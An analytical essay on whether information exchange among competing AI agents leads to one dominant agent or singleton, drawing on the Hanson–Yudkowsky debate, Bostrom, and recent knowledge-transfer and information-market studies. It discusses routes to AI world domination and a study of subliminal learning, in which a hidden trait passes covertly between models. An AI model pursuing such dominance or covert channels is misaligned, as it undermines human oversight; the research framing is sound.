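# Whether trading information among AI agents leads to a single dominant agent

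## What the question means

Several AI systems, built by different developers or working for different owners, may one day compete for customers, computing power and political influence. Some of each system's discoveries would reach the others because they were leaked, given away or sold. People who study the long-term future of AI disagree about where that leads. Some expect the exchange of knowledge to keep the competitors close in ability, as it often does among firms. Others expect one system to pull so far ahead that it ends up in charge, even if it sells or leaks some of what it knows.

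The dispute goes back at least to late 2008, when Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued in a series of blog posts over whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts ("foom" is their word for such a sudden leap in ability). In one of them, Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008), two imaginary observers who have never seen an intelligence argue about what early humans will do. The Believer expects humans to leave every other species behind by building on one another's ideas. The Skeptic answers with Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which says that even a party who is worse at everything can gain from trade with a better one. He says chimpanzees share 95 per cent of the human genome, so they should be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas.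 The Believer thinks that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than anything the chimpanzee could give back would be worth.

Hanson replied in the comments in November 2008 that Yudkowsky had not yet given an argument on the central point. He asked, about a society like ours but with one or more AIs, "why would innovations discovered by a single AI not spread soon to the others"? He also asked why an AI with no particular goodwill towards humans would not use its innovations to trade instead of making war.

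Hanson presented these points as one challenge, but they are in tension. A seller can get little for an innovation that spreads within weeks, since buyers can wait. If the innovation doesn't spread, it can be sold for more, but it may also make war feasible.

Another comment under *Surprised by Brains* explains the reasoning. Early humans could not pass a useful brain mutation to chimpanzees, so the innovation spread only as humans themselves spread. Among humans, ideas also spread by imitation and talk, which has limited the advantage of having an idea first. The commenter asked what barrier would stop that from continuing. Yudkowsky said the barrier lies in the minds themselves, since a human, for example, could not simply adopt an improvement to an AI's cognitive machinery.

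### Singleton, decisive strategic advantage, multipolar outcome

Most of the vocabulary for the possible outcomes comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Among other powers, the agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that stays out of sight and enforces a few background rules. Even a moral code could qualify if everybody followed it and it enforced itself. A world government would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth.

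A singleton is the end state. An agent might reach it by its own strength if it had a decisive strategic advantage, which *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) describes as technological and other superiority "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An agent can hold such an advantage and leave it unused. Bostrom's example is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons. The United States may have had a decisive military advantage or been in a position to get one. Some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, urged it to threaten or launch a first strike, but it did neither.

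Koichi Takahashi, a researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN, used a stricter definition than Bostrom's. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, required "effective countermeasures against all possible moves by the opponents". A country that could conquer the world but would lose its capital to retaliation in the process might meet Bostrom's definition but not Takahashi's. Both definitions depend on the opposition at the time. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry on the EA Forum, illustrates this with a technology that would have been enough to take over the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough now. According to the entry, dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, so an agent able to wreck civilisation may not be able to rule it.

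*Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter on multipolar outcomes, describes a multipolar outcome as a situation where no single agent takes over the world. Since that is true early in any race, this report uses the term only for a lasting state in which several independent agents hold substantial power. Takahashi uses "multipolar scenario" more loosely, for a world where treaties or other outside factors keep any agent from gaining a decisive advantage, though a later shift in power could still produce a singleton. He uses "ecosystem scenario" for a world where machine performance hits a limit before any agent gains that advantage.

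People disagree about the likely outcome as well as the definitions. *Superintelligence 17* names Hanson as perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that multipolar outcomes are more likely. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton.

### Outgrowing the others, or joining them

An agent can become a singleton by gaining a decisive lead through some breakthrough and then using that lead to stop its rivals from catching up. Several agents of comparable strength can also create a singleton by agreement, through a treaty with real enforcement or, for AIs, perhaps by merging.

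While it had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, the United States could have launched a first strike, which it never did, or bargained. Bostrom recounts that under the Baruch plan of 1946, it would have given up its monopoly, and an international agency would have controlled nuclear technology and the mining of uranium and thorium. The permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their vetoes on nuclear weapons. Stalin rejected the plan because he saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies.

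Hanson's question bears directly on outgrowing. If knowledge spreads fast enough to keep capabilities close, nobody gets a decisive lead. The effect on agreement is less obvious. Near-equals have a reason to make terms, since none of them can expect to win alone, but more of them may have to agree. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) thought that coordination might be easier if fewer actors initially had advanced AI, and that openness therefore seems to lower the probability of a singleton. He treated this separately from the danger that a small group captures the future. A singleton can carry out the wishes of billions of people, so a person could consistently hope for one while fearing capture by a small group. "A single dominant agent" covers both cases, so anyone arguing about dominance has to specify which they mean.

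### Why information is an odd thing to compete over

When one agent takes a computer chip, other agents can't use it, but agents can share knowledge without leaving less of it for anyone. Economists call goods that can be shared this way nonrival, and Bostrom counts software and knowledge about algorithms among them. Yudkowsky made the same distinction in a comment on one of Hanson's posts: several actors can in principle use one good design, unless patents prevent it, whereas an AI that takes over the poorly defended computing power on the internet may then defend it against other AIs.

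Holders can keep nonrival knowledge secret, sometimes for a very long time. China kept its monopoly on silk production for over two thousand years, and the penalty for revealing the techniques was death. Secrets can also end without anybody betraying them. British government cryptographers had known two of the central ideas of public-key encryption since the early 1970s and kept them secret, but academic cryptographers worked them out independently and published them in 1976 and 1978.

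An agent that receives information also needs the resources to use it. In Bostrom's example, a mining company invents a way to reach previously inaccessible ore. Even if every competitor is free to copy the technique, the inventor profits because it owns deposits that the technique makes more valuable. In AI, the equivalent of those deposits is mainly computing power. If every developer had the same algorithms, he argues, the main remaining causes of unequal performance would be unequal access to computation and data. Data can be copied as easily as code, so access to it stays unequal only as long as its owners withhold it, but a chip that one developer is using is unavailable to others.

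Assuming equal access to technology has a limited effect, because it means that every agent can use the same methods at the same time, but not that they all have the same number of chips. The assumption is also idealised. Copying and implementing an idea takes time and effort, so the originator has a short monopoly even if it explains the idea freely. Takahashi assumes a milder version, in which technology spreads at a constant rate and everyone has an invention after a certain time. The outcome then depends heavily on how long this takes compared with how fast the leader improves.

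### Leak, gift, sale and mutual sharing

Information exchange here means any transfer of useful knowledge between agents. Transfers differ in who chooses the recipient and in what the sender gets in return.

When information leaks, its holder hasn't chosen to share it and gets nothing in return. Bostrom relates that around AD 300 a Japanese expedition obtained some silkworm eggs and abducted four Chinese girls, whom it forced to explain how to make silk. The mere news that an invention works can also count as a leak, because rivals learn that the effort is worth making even if they don't learn how the invention works.

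A gift is deliberate, and the recipient gives nothing in return. A developer that publishes its source code gives it to everyone at once, usually for its own reasons. A software firm may give a program away to sell consulting, and researchers like to publish because it shows future employers what they can do. Gifts also need a willing recipient. At Reykjavík in 1986, Ronald Reagan proposed to share the technology of his missile-defence programme with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev replied that the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows, and he took the offer for a ruse.

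A seller of information gets paid and can choose its customers and what to keep back. In Hanson's thought experiment, the firm UberTool "may sell some minor patents along the way" but keeps its main improvements to itself. It uses each one to make better tools for its own toolmakers, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries.

In mutual sharing, the parties exchange knowledge. The United States, for example, worked with Britain and Canada on the atomic bomb while hiding the project from the Soviet Union, also a wartime ally. Hanson says such deals are easier among firms that hold large stakes in one another, belong to a cooperative, or share values, since each of these makes a competitor's win less painful. But one member may still use the joint results in a covert project of its own, which would be a leak for the others.

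### Measuring concentration

"Close together" and "dominant" need numbers. Take three agents, A, B and C, who hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of whatever is at stake. The simplest measure is the largest share, here 0.50. The lead ratio $r$ divides the leader's capability by a follower's; against the nearest follower it is 50/30, or about 1.67. The Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to judge how concentrated a market is, adds up the squares of all the shares:

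$$H = \sum_i s_i^2 = 0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$$

With three agents, the sum of squared shares runs from 1/3, when all are equal, to 1, when one has everything. Shares of 90, 5 and 5 per cent give 0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.815. The reciprocal is easier to picture because it gives the number of equal agents that would be just as concentrated, which is about 2.6 for a sum of 0.38 and 1.2 for 0.815.

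Now suppose the original shares are shares of computing power, and A discovers a method that doubles the output of any amount of computing power. The table shows each agent's share of total output, excluding any payment, depending on who gets the method.

| Who has the method | A, B, C (per cent) | Lead ratio, A to B | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50, 30, 20 | 1.67 | 0.38 |
| A alone | 66.7, 20, 13.3 | 3.33 | 0.50 |
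| A and B | 55.6, 33.3, 11.1 | 1.67 | 0.43 |
| All three | 50, 30, 20 | 1.67 | 0.38 |

If A shares the method with everyone, the agents' shares again follow the distribution of chips, which was already unequal. If A sells it only to B, the old lead ratio between A and B returns, and anyone who looked only at that ratio would miss that C has lost almost half its share. C is worse off than when A kept the method to itself, because it now faces two improved competitors.

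None of these measures shows whether a singleton exists. Three agents with 34, 33 and 33 per cent of output have an index barely above the minimum, but they form a singleton if a treaty with real enforcement binds them to one decision-making body. An agent with 90 per cent of output may be unable to make the other two do anything.

### Capability, wealth and power

A dominant agent's share could be of capability, wealth or power. Capability is what an agent can do, wealth is what it owns and can spend, and power is what it can bring about when others resist. The three often rise together, and many arguments on this subject move from one to another with no explanation of how one is converted into the other.

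Douglas Engelbart's long technical lead brought him neither a fortune nor control over anyone. He and his team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, years ahead of almost everybody, and they used their own tools to build better ones. Hanson cited him as the nearest thing to a real UberTool. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that effective tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the loop from better tools to better toolmakers had been too weak in Engelbart's case but need not be for an AI.

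Wealth is also an unreliable measure of power. Bostrom points out that a frontrunner may be especially exposed to expropriation, taxation or a break-up under anti-monopoly law. These measures work only while someone else is strong enough to impose them.

Takahashi argues that even a real advantage in thinking may bring little power. Agents gain on one another by predicting what the others will do, and the computation needed for many prediction problems grows so steeply with their size that extra computing power brings only logarithmic returns. Suppose an agent looks ahead by checking every possible sequence of moves, with thirty options at each step. Ten times the computing power lets it look about two-thirds of a step further (log 10 / log 30 ≈ 0.68). Takahashi concludes that an agent would need overwhelming superiority to be sure of beating the others. But he allows that an agent that gains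 a large advantage in resources by luck might turn it into a decisive one before the rest catch up. A model in which capabilities converge in the long run therefore does not rule out one agent seizing power before they do.

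## Whether one AI can use what another has learned

Leaked or traded knowledge keeps rivals close in ability only if the recipients can use it. Yudkowsky doubted that AIs of different designs could use each other's knowledge, and he thought the AI programs of 2008 already supported his view. Hanson (2008), in *Test Near, Apply Far*, had asked for this kind of evidence. He argued that a new theory about the distant future should first be shown to work on cases close at hand, where people know enough to catch its mistakes. We now have far more such cases on this question than either of them had.

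### Why Yudkowsky expected growth to stay local

*Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, which Yudkowsky posted in December 2008, starts from the future he thought Hanson expected. In that future, a large and varied population of AIs trade knowledge and skills, and the whole economy improves together. Each AI is as good as a person in its own field, but none is as good as a person overall. Yudkowsky warned that he might be attacking a straw man.

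He objected first to the idea of specialist AIs. Human abilities depend on many parts of the brain exchanging information, so he didn't expect an AI to match humans at biology research, for example, unless it had a whole mind that could learn other jobs too. An AI that could do only one job would be like a global economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers. If he was right, AIs would have less need for one another's skills.

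Yudkowsky noted that an AI programmer in 2008 could not buy ready-made cognitive content (what a mind has learned and can use). Chess programmers could get databases of past games, but each program still had to do its own learning from that raw data. He attributed this to the way minds form concepts. Suppose two AIs see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of it and builds further ideas on that concept, so their thoughts end up "written in a different language", even if both AIs run the same source code. They could begin a common language by matching the concepts they formed from the same apple, but somebody would have to design that language for them. He expected this work to be immense for AIs with different architectures.

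From there the argument turns on cost. Say that relearning a skill from raw data costs an AI $L$, that a translator between two designs costs $T$ to build, and that each skill then costs $m$ to bring across. Importing $n$ skills is cheaper than relearning them only if

$$T + nm < nL, \quad \text{or} \quad n > \frac{T}{L - m}$$

With $T = 450$, $L = 10$ and $m = 1$, the translator recovers its cost after 50 skills. If cheaper computing halves $L$ and leaves the other costs unchanged, that rises to 113. Yudkowsky likewise argued that the cheaper computing gets, the easier it is to share the data and redo the learning. He also expected growing sophistication to make sharing harder at first and then easier.

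He thought the same barriers would keep other AIs from using the improvements an AI made to its own code. A general insight, such as a better algorithm for a task that many minds perform, would be easier to share. But an AI able to understand and install one would already be able to do AI research, and he thought the explosive growth might well begin before many AIs had reached that level. If AIs can't buy skills or code from one another, each keeps its own improvements and the further gains that build on them, and one AI can get far ahead of the rest.

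Yudkowsky allowed for exceptions. Programmers might deliberately build a family of AIs on the same code, a "code-clade", whose members could trade with one another, and the need for translation seemed to him less likely to stop superintelligences in the long run. If he was wrong and diverse AIs did get most of their improvements from one another, he argued, their growth would be collective but would still leave humans behind, because nobody can install such improvements in a biological brain.

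### Hanson's case for standards

Three days later, in *Shared AI Wins*, Hanson replied that almost every technology starts out in a confusing variety of styles. There were once steam-powered cars, for example, and mail that travelled through pneumatic tubes. As people build real versions and learn what works, the popular approach gets locked in, and anyone who keeps to an unusual standard tends to be marginalized. Hanson took the incompatible designs Yudkowsky had seen at AI conferences as a sign that the field was young. He added that commercial developers try much harder than "visionaries" to match standards. In the formula, a common standard lowers $T$ and also raises $n$, because there is more to import.

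Hanson also thought that an AI would need a great deal of content, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share it. He gave Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a database by hand, as an example of content an AI could start with. He called the idea of getting human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture "pure fantasy".

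In a closing post the next day, Hanson reduced the dispute to the relative importance of content and architecture. He used "content" for a system's small modular features and "architecture" for its most important and least modular ones. If AIs improve mainly by accumulating content that developers share, the whole sector may grow very quickly, but it is hard to see one project getting vastly ahead. A runaway project would need a dense series of architectural insights. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million ($2^{20}$), but Hanson thought even that would be nowhere near enough.

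The commenter on *Surprised by Brains* who contrasted human ideas with genes, which stop at the species boundary, also granted that differences in language, culture and standards slow the spread of ideas. Yudkowsky replied that humans can now deliberately move genes between species, but needed a large technological advantage to do so. If AIs of different design are like people with different native languages, exchange can begin early, but if they are more like separate species, it may begin only after one of them has won.

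Neural networks have channels of both kinds. Developers have five main ways to pass what one network has learned to another, and these differ in how closely related the two networks must be. Two networks share an ancestor if developers made both by further training the same earlier trained model.

| Method | Same architecture needed? | Common ancestor needed? | What the sender has to expose |
|---|---|---|---|
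| Training on outputs | No | No | Its answers |
| Averaging weights | Yes | Yes, in practice | All its weights |
| Translating representations | No | No, but relatives may not need a translator | Its encodings of many texts |
| Passing internal states | No, given a trained translator | No | Its working state on every question |
| Written skills and tools | No | No | The text or program |

### Training on another model's outputs

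Distillation is the nearest thing to imitation among neural networks. A developer gives one model, the teacher, a large set of prompts and records its answers. The developer then adjusts the weights of another model, the student, until its answers resemble the teacher's. (Weights are the numbers that training sets inside a network.) If the teacher's probabilities for each possible answer are available too, the developer can minimise

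$$\sum_x \sum_y p_T(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_T(y \mid x)}{p_S(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that teacher and student assign to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. The sum reaches zero only when the two agree on every prompt. For language models this version is simplest when both split text into the same units. Training on the written answers alone has no such requirement, and the two networks can be built quite differently. By 2023 hobbyists were using it to move some of GPT-4's knowledge and behaviour into versions of LLaMA, a model from Meta, although OpenAI had never released GPT-4's weights.

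A student can also pick up things that its training text never mentions. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who prompted a teacher to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue sequences of numbers. Students trained on these sequences, which contained no reference to cats, sometimes took up the obsession anyway, and one gave answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Cloud and colleagues also showed it in a Qwen model from Alibaba, and another group found it in one of Google's Gemma models.

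A short calculation shows why a common ancestor would matter here. Suppose teacher and student start from identical weights, and treat the teacher's trait as a small change $\delta$ in its weights. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs then shift by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ towards those outputs, its weights move by $\eta J^{\top} J \delta$. The part of this movement that points in the teacher's direction is proportional to

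$$\delta^{\top} J^{\top} J \delta = \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

So the step never moves the student away from the teacher, even if the prompts are only about numbers. The argument fails if the student started from different weights, because $\delta$ then has no particular meaning for the student. Cloud and colleagues did not observe the effect when the teacher and student had different base models.

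*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. That would make the hidden channel even narrower. The explanation is harder to check for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI does not give details of its fine-tuning procedure. In any case, a preference for cats is not a skill, and a rival with a different base model would have to learn a skill from the content of the teacher's answers.

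### Averaging weights

Developers can also combine two networks by averaging their corresponding weights. This can work well if both networks were fine-tuned from the same original model, but it usually fails if they were trained separately, even if their architectures are identical.

Each of the two units multiplies the input $x$ by a weight and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network multiplies each unit's result by a second weight and adds the two products. In network A, both weights are $+1$ for the first unit and $-1$ for the second, so the output always equals the input. For $x = 3$, the first unit passes on 3 and the second passes on zero. For $x = -3$, the first unit passes on zero and the second passes on 3, which its second weight turns into $-3$. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, so it computes the same function. But averaging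 the weights of A and B makes every weight zero, so the resulting network outputs zero for every input.

This is a small-scale version of the apple problem, since the two networks have learned the same thing but neither can use the other's version of it. Models fine-tuned from the same ancestor avoid the problem because they inherit the same assignment of functions to units. In that respect averaging resembles breeding, which works within a species, and Yudkowsky's exception for code-clades covers it. He perhaps didn't foresee how large a clade can get when a developer publishes a model's weights and anyone can fine-tune a copy.

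### Translating internal representations

Networks without a common ancestor need a translator. One way to test how hard a translator is to build is to use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of texts, so that similar texts get similar lists. Each embedding model has its own coordinates. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to translate between such models without any text that both models had encoded.

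Their system, vec2vec, uses an input adapter to convert each model's embeddings into a shared space and an output adapter to convert them into the other model's coordinates. Training rewards the adapters for producing translations that a separate network can't tell from genuine embeddings, for returning an embedding to its starting point after a round trip, and for preserving the relations between texts. In the main tests, the two models encoded separate sets of a million short passages.

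Jha and colleagues then checked how often a translated embedding was closer to the correct target than to any of the other 8,191 texts in its batch. Across twenty pairings of five models, translated embeddings matched in this way 82 to 100 per cent of the time. Untranslated embeddings almost never matched between models built on different underlying networks. But three of the models were built on BERT, an older language model from Google, and among those three, untranslated embeddings matched 99 to 100 per cent of the time.

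The translators did worse on unfamiliar material. On medical records, translations between models with different underlying networks produced the right match in 1 to 60 per cent of cases. Translations into CLIP, a model trained partly on images, succeeded at most 35 per cent of the time. In one pairing, accuracy was about 1 per cent with 10,000 embeddings from one of the models and 81 per cent with 50,000. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

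Yudkowsky was right that separately trained networks represent concepts differently. But their representations can be similar enough in structure for a machine to learn to translate between them by itself. Jha and colleagues conjecture that networks with the same objective and the same kind of data converge on a universal structure. Their evidence comes mostly from small models, and an embedding represents what a passage is about, which is less than knowing how to prove a theorem.

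### Passing internal states directly

*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) came closer to letting models trade thoughts. While a language model processes a question, it stores intermediate results for each word or part of a word in a key-value cache, which it uses to write the answer. Earlier methods shared caches only within one model or between models with the same structure, such as those fine-tuned from a common base, but *Cache-to-Cache* connected models from different families.

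In their system, both models process the same question. The software matches up the models' word pieces and layers, and a separate network, the fuser, combines the sender's cache with the receiver's and adds the result to the receiver's cache. A gate for each layer controls whether the result is added. Training changes only the fuser and leaves both models as they were.

The main receiver was a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters (its adjustable weights), which averaged 37 per cent by itself on four multiple-choice tests. Adding a cache from another model raised its average by 9.6 to 11.9 points, depending on which of three senders supplied it. These scores were also 3.1 to 5.4 points higher than when the receiver read an analysis written by the sender. One sender ignored instructions so often that it scored about 1 or 2 per cent by itself on three of the tests, yet the receiver gained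 the most from it. When Fu and colleagues replaced the receiver's cache with a translated one instead of adding to it, the average fell to 20.7 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

Less of the improvement came from the other model's knowledge than the headline figures suggest. Fu and colleagues ran two comparisons for one of the senders, a Qwen model of about the same ability as the receiver. Fine-tuning the receiver alone on the same data brought its average score to 41.5 per cent. Using a fuser to connect the receiver to a second copy of itself brought the score to 46.4, and connecting it to the sender brought the score to 48.0. By this reckoning, only about 1.5 of the 11 points depended on using a different model. A stronger sender should have more to contribute, and in further tests the gains generally rose with the sender's size.

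The translator is also large. The fuser had 478 million trainable parameters, compared with 596 million in the entire receiver, and each sender-receiver pair needs its own fuser. Ten designs that all exchanged caches in both directions would need 90. With a common space like vec2vec's, they would need only ten input and ten output adapters, which illustrates Hanson's case for standards. Fu and colleagues describe scaling to many models this efficiently as an open problem.

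Larger receivers gained less because they already had more of the sender's knowledge, and a much weaker sender could mislead a strong receiver. This transfer therefore helps a follower more than a leader. But the follower's weights don't change, and the leader has to process every question along with it, so the follower loses the benefit if the leader disconnects. A student model trained on a teacher's answers, by contrast, keeps what it has learned.

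### Written skills and tools

An agent can also write down what it has worked out as instructions or a program, and another agent can add the instructions to its prompt or run the program. The two agents' networks don't need to be related, as long as the recipient can follow the instructions. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (2024) and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (2025) set common formats for using tools and exchanging messages, although Fu and colleagues consider such formats too rigid for open-ended collaboration.

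Fu and colleagues compared the fuser with written analyses from the sender. These notes raised the receiver's average score by 5.5 to 8.8 points, between half and three-quarters of the fuser's gain, without the need to train a translator. Text was less dependable, though. When the researchers swapped the roles of two small models, the notes lowered the new receiver's score on one test by 6.3 points, while the cache raised it by about 5.

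Each of those notes concerned a single question, so they are little evidence about skills that an agent can reuse. A tested program is probably a better case for exchange, since the recipient can run it without understanding how it works. Using a tool takes much less knowledge than installing a change in one's own mind, though Yudkowsky assumed that an AI would have to understand an algorithm to import it. But running a program does not make an agent any better at inventing the next one.

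### How the 2008 arguments have held up

People who have reread the exchange since large language models arrived still disagree about who won it. Hanson's supporters point out that most leading models have converged on one architecture, the transformer, so an improvement to it can help systems for speech, images and text. They also note that developers have connected image networks to language models without great difficulty. Yudkowsky's supporters answer that developers still train most new models from scratch, that weight averaging needs a shared starting point, which most pairs of large models lack, and that nobody can easily move a fact from one language model to another. Language models may also trade little because they have trained on much the same text, so each has learned little that the others lack.

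Yudkowsky was right that a new AI mostly starts with data and redoes the learning. But growth doesn't have to stay local, because a teacher's answers are also data, and they contain the results of its learning. A student that relearns from them is importing cognitive content. Distillation doesn't make a translator easier to build, but it reduces $L$, since the teacher has already done much of the searching. Yudkowsky counted easy relearning as a reason for AIs not to exchange what they had learned, but it has become one of the main ways for a follower to learn from a leader.

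Hanson was right that designs would converge and that sharing would become easier, but he was wrong to favour Cyc as the source of content. Today's leading models draw almost nothing from Cyc. They learned from large amounts of text that nobody had sorted into facts, which is close to what he called a fantasy. But he also told Yudkowsky that an AI would have to inherit large parts of humanity's accumulated content, and models do that by training on human writing.

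Present evidence suggests that different AIs are more like people who speak different languages than like separate species. But that evidence comes from networks that humans designed similarly and trained on similar material, and the largest model in the cache experiments had 14 billion parameters. An AI that redesigned itself might abandon the common architecture, and translators made for its old design would then stop working. Its programs and explanations would still be useful as long as others could run or follow them. None of these experiments involved a gap as wide as the chimpanzee's, which was too wide for any explanation to be worth the effort.

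Without such a gap, a follower is limited mainly by what the leader exposes. A developer that sells its model's answers gives competitors data they can use for distillation, even if it keeps the weights secret. If the developer uses its best model only internally and publishes nothing, competitors gain nothing from having a compatible design.

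## When an AI gains by selling or withholding information

A developer that keeps its best methods secret prevents competitors from learning from them, but it also earns nothing from selling them. Ideas are harder to sell than computer chips, for a reason the economist Kenneth Arrow gave in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they already have it and don't need to pay.

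### The disclosure problem

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a small model of this. A seller has an invention worth $\omega$ if a buyer invests in it, but only $\alpha_0\omega$ if the seller develops it alone, where $\alpha_0$ lies between 0 and 1. The seller can reveal all or part of the invention, and the buyer can then pay for what it has seen or use it without paying. Using it without paying is always more profitable, so the seller, foreseeing this, reveals nothing. If $\omega = 100$ and $\alpha_0 = 0.6$, the seller gets 60, and the 40 that a sale would have added is lost.

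Selling the information unseen doesn't help much. *Conditional Recall* (2025) explains that buyers will then offer only the average price, so the owners of the most valuable information leave, and the market eventually holds nothing of value. Suppose three insights are worth 90, 60 and 30 to a buyer, and each owner could earn almost as much by using its insight instead of selling it. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most 60, so the owner of the best one withdraws. The average of the other two is 45, so the next owner withdraws as well, leaving only the worst insight for sale.

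### Contracts, reputation and agents that forget

A seller could ask the buyer to sign a non-disclosure agreement, or could patent the idea first. Either way, the seller can act only after the buyer misuses the idea, and must then notice the misuse, prove it and go to court. Stephenson and colleagues point out that it is hard to observe what somebody does with an idea. They cite a 2009 study of 1,600 start-ups seeking funding, which found that many deals never form, perhaps because founders fear imitation.

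Reputation can replace the courts if the two sides expect to trade again. Say that a buyer who refuses to pay saves the price $P$ but loses a profit of $s$ on every later purchase, and that it values a profit one period away at a fraction $\delta$ of the same profit today. It pays if

$$P \le \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,s$$

With $P = 10$, $s = 4$ and $\delta = 0.8$, the right-hand side is 16, so the buyer pays. If the buyer thinks the race may end soon, $\delta$ is lower. At $\delta = 0.5$, the right-hand side is only 4, so the buyer cheats. In 2008, Hanson wrote that when the best competitor can end up far ahead of the rest, all of them should worry more that the current round will be their last. Yudkowsky added that competitors share less when they are thinking about being first to a single great prize. Reputation therefore protects sales of routine improvements much better than sales of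 an insight that might decide the contest.

The parties could also hire a trusted third party to inspect the information. *Conditional Recall* warns that if lawyers who did this were scarce, they would take much of the value for themselves. AI agents could do the job more cheaply, because their owners can delete what the agents have seen.

Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, simulated a market of this kind, stocked with passages from 725 research papers. A buyer's agent posted a question and a budget, and sellers' agents replied with whole passages and prices. The buyer's agent read the passages, paid for the ones it wanted and forgot the rest. In one test, each agent chose among three passages, one of which was certain to answer the question. GPT-4 bought only that passage 17 per cent more often when it could read the contents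 than when it saw only titles, compared with 18 per cent for Llama 2 and 5 per cent for GPT-3.5. But the market's operator controlled the buyers' agents and made them forget the passages they didn't buy, so sellers had to trust the operator.

Stephenson and colleagues would rely on hardware instead. Their two agents meet inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner isn't meant to be able to read. If the agents agree, the program releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller; otherwise, it deletes everything. Under the paper's assumed bargaining rule, the two sides split the gain from trade equally, so in the example above the seller would get 80 and the buyer 20.

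The protection has a ceiling. The scheme divides the secret among several hardware providers, so that $k$ of them would have to collude to steal it. If $p$ is the chance of detecting a break-in at any one provider and $C$ is the penalty, the secret is safe up to a value of

$$\Phi = \frac{k\,\bigl(1-(1-p)^k\bigr)}{(1-p)^k}\;C$$

Three providers and a 50% chance of detection would protect a secret worth up to 21 times the penalty. That may be enough for most inventions, but it would not be enough for one that let its owner take control of the world, because the thieves might then be impossible to punish.

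Language models also make poor use of secure hardware when selling information. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten models to answer a buyer's questions about inventions they were selling. Another model scored how much each reply disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The average was 0.30 when the prompt described an ordinary setting and 0.45 when it claimed that the conversation was inside secure hardware. A successful security check raised the average only to 0.47, while a failed one lowered it to 0.09. Some models disclosed less after a successful check. GPT-4o's score fell by 0.53, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 0.24 to 0.64. None of the conversations took place in real secure hardware, so the models that stayed silent were, in a sense, right. Still, an agent that discloses less after a successful check will miss many of the sales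 that secure hardware makes possible.

### Absolute and relative aims

If the disclosure problem is solved, whether the agents trade depends on what they want. For example, a leader might have 100 units of wealth and a follower 50, and exchanging information would create 30 more. The leader starts with 66.7 per cent of their combined wealth.

| How they divide the 30 | Leader, follower | Leader's share (per cent) |
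|---|---|---|
| All to the follower | 100, 80 | 55.6 |
| Equally | 115, 65 | 63.9 |
| In proportion to wealth | 120, 60 | 66.7 |
| All to the leader | 130, 50 | 72.2 |

Any division that gives both agents something benefits both if they care only about how much they have. But if they care only about their share, no division can benefit both, because the shares always add up to 100 per cent and one can rise only if the other falls. The proportional division leaves both agents indifferent.

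Real agents could fall anywhere between these cases. Suppose each one counts every unit its rival gains as a loss of $w$ units to itself. If the leader's part of the 30 is $g$, the leader benefits when $g > w(30-g)$ and the follower when $30-g > wg$. Both benefit if

$$\frac{30w}{1+w} < g < \frac{30}{1+w}$$

At $w = 0.5$, any $g$ between 10 and 20 works. The range disappears only when $w$ reaches 1, so two agents can still make a deal even if they resent each other's success quite a bit.

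An agent can have relative aims without being envious. It may only want to be left alone, but if a rival with 80 per cent of the world's wealth could overpower it, it has to care about the rival's share.

Agents with absolute aims may keep trading for a long time, and then how they divide the gains matters more than the size of each deal. If the leader receives the same fraction of the gains every time, its share of total wealth moves towards that fraction, wherever it started. Ten exchanges like the one above, split equally, would leave the leader with 250 and the follower with 200. The leader's share would then be 55.6 per cent, and further trades would bring it closer to 50. Trade increases the leader's share only when the leader gets a larger fraction of the gains than it already has of the wealth.

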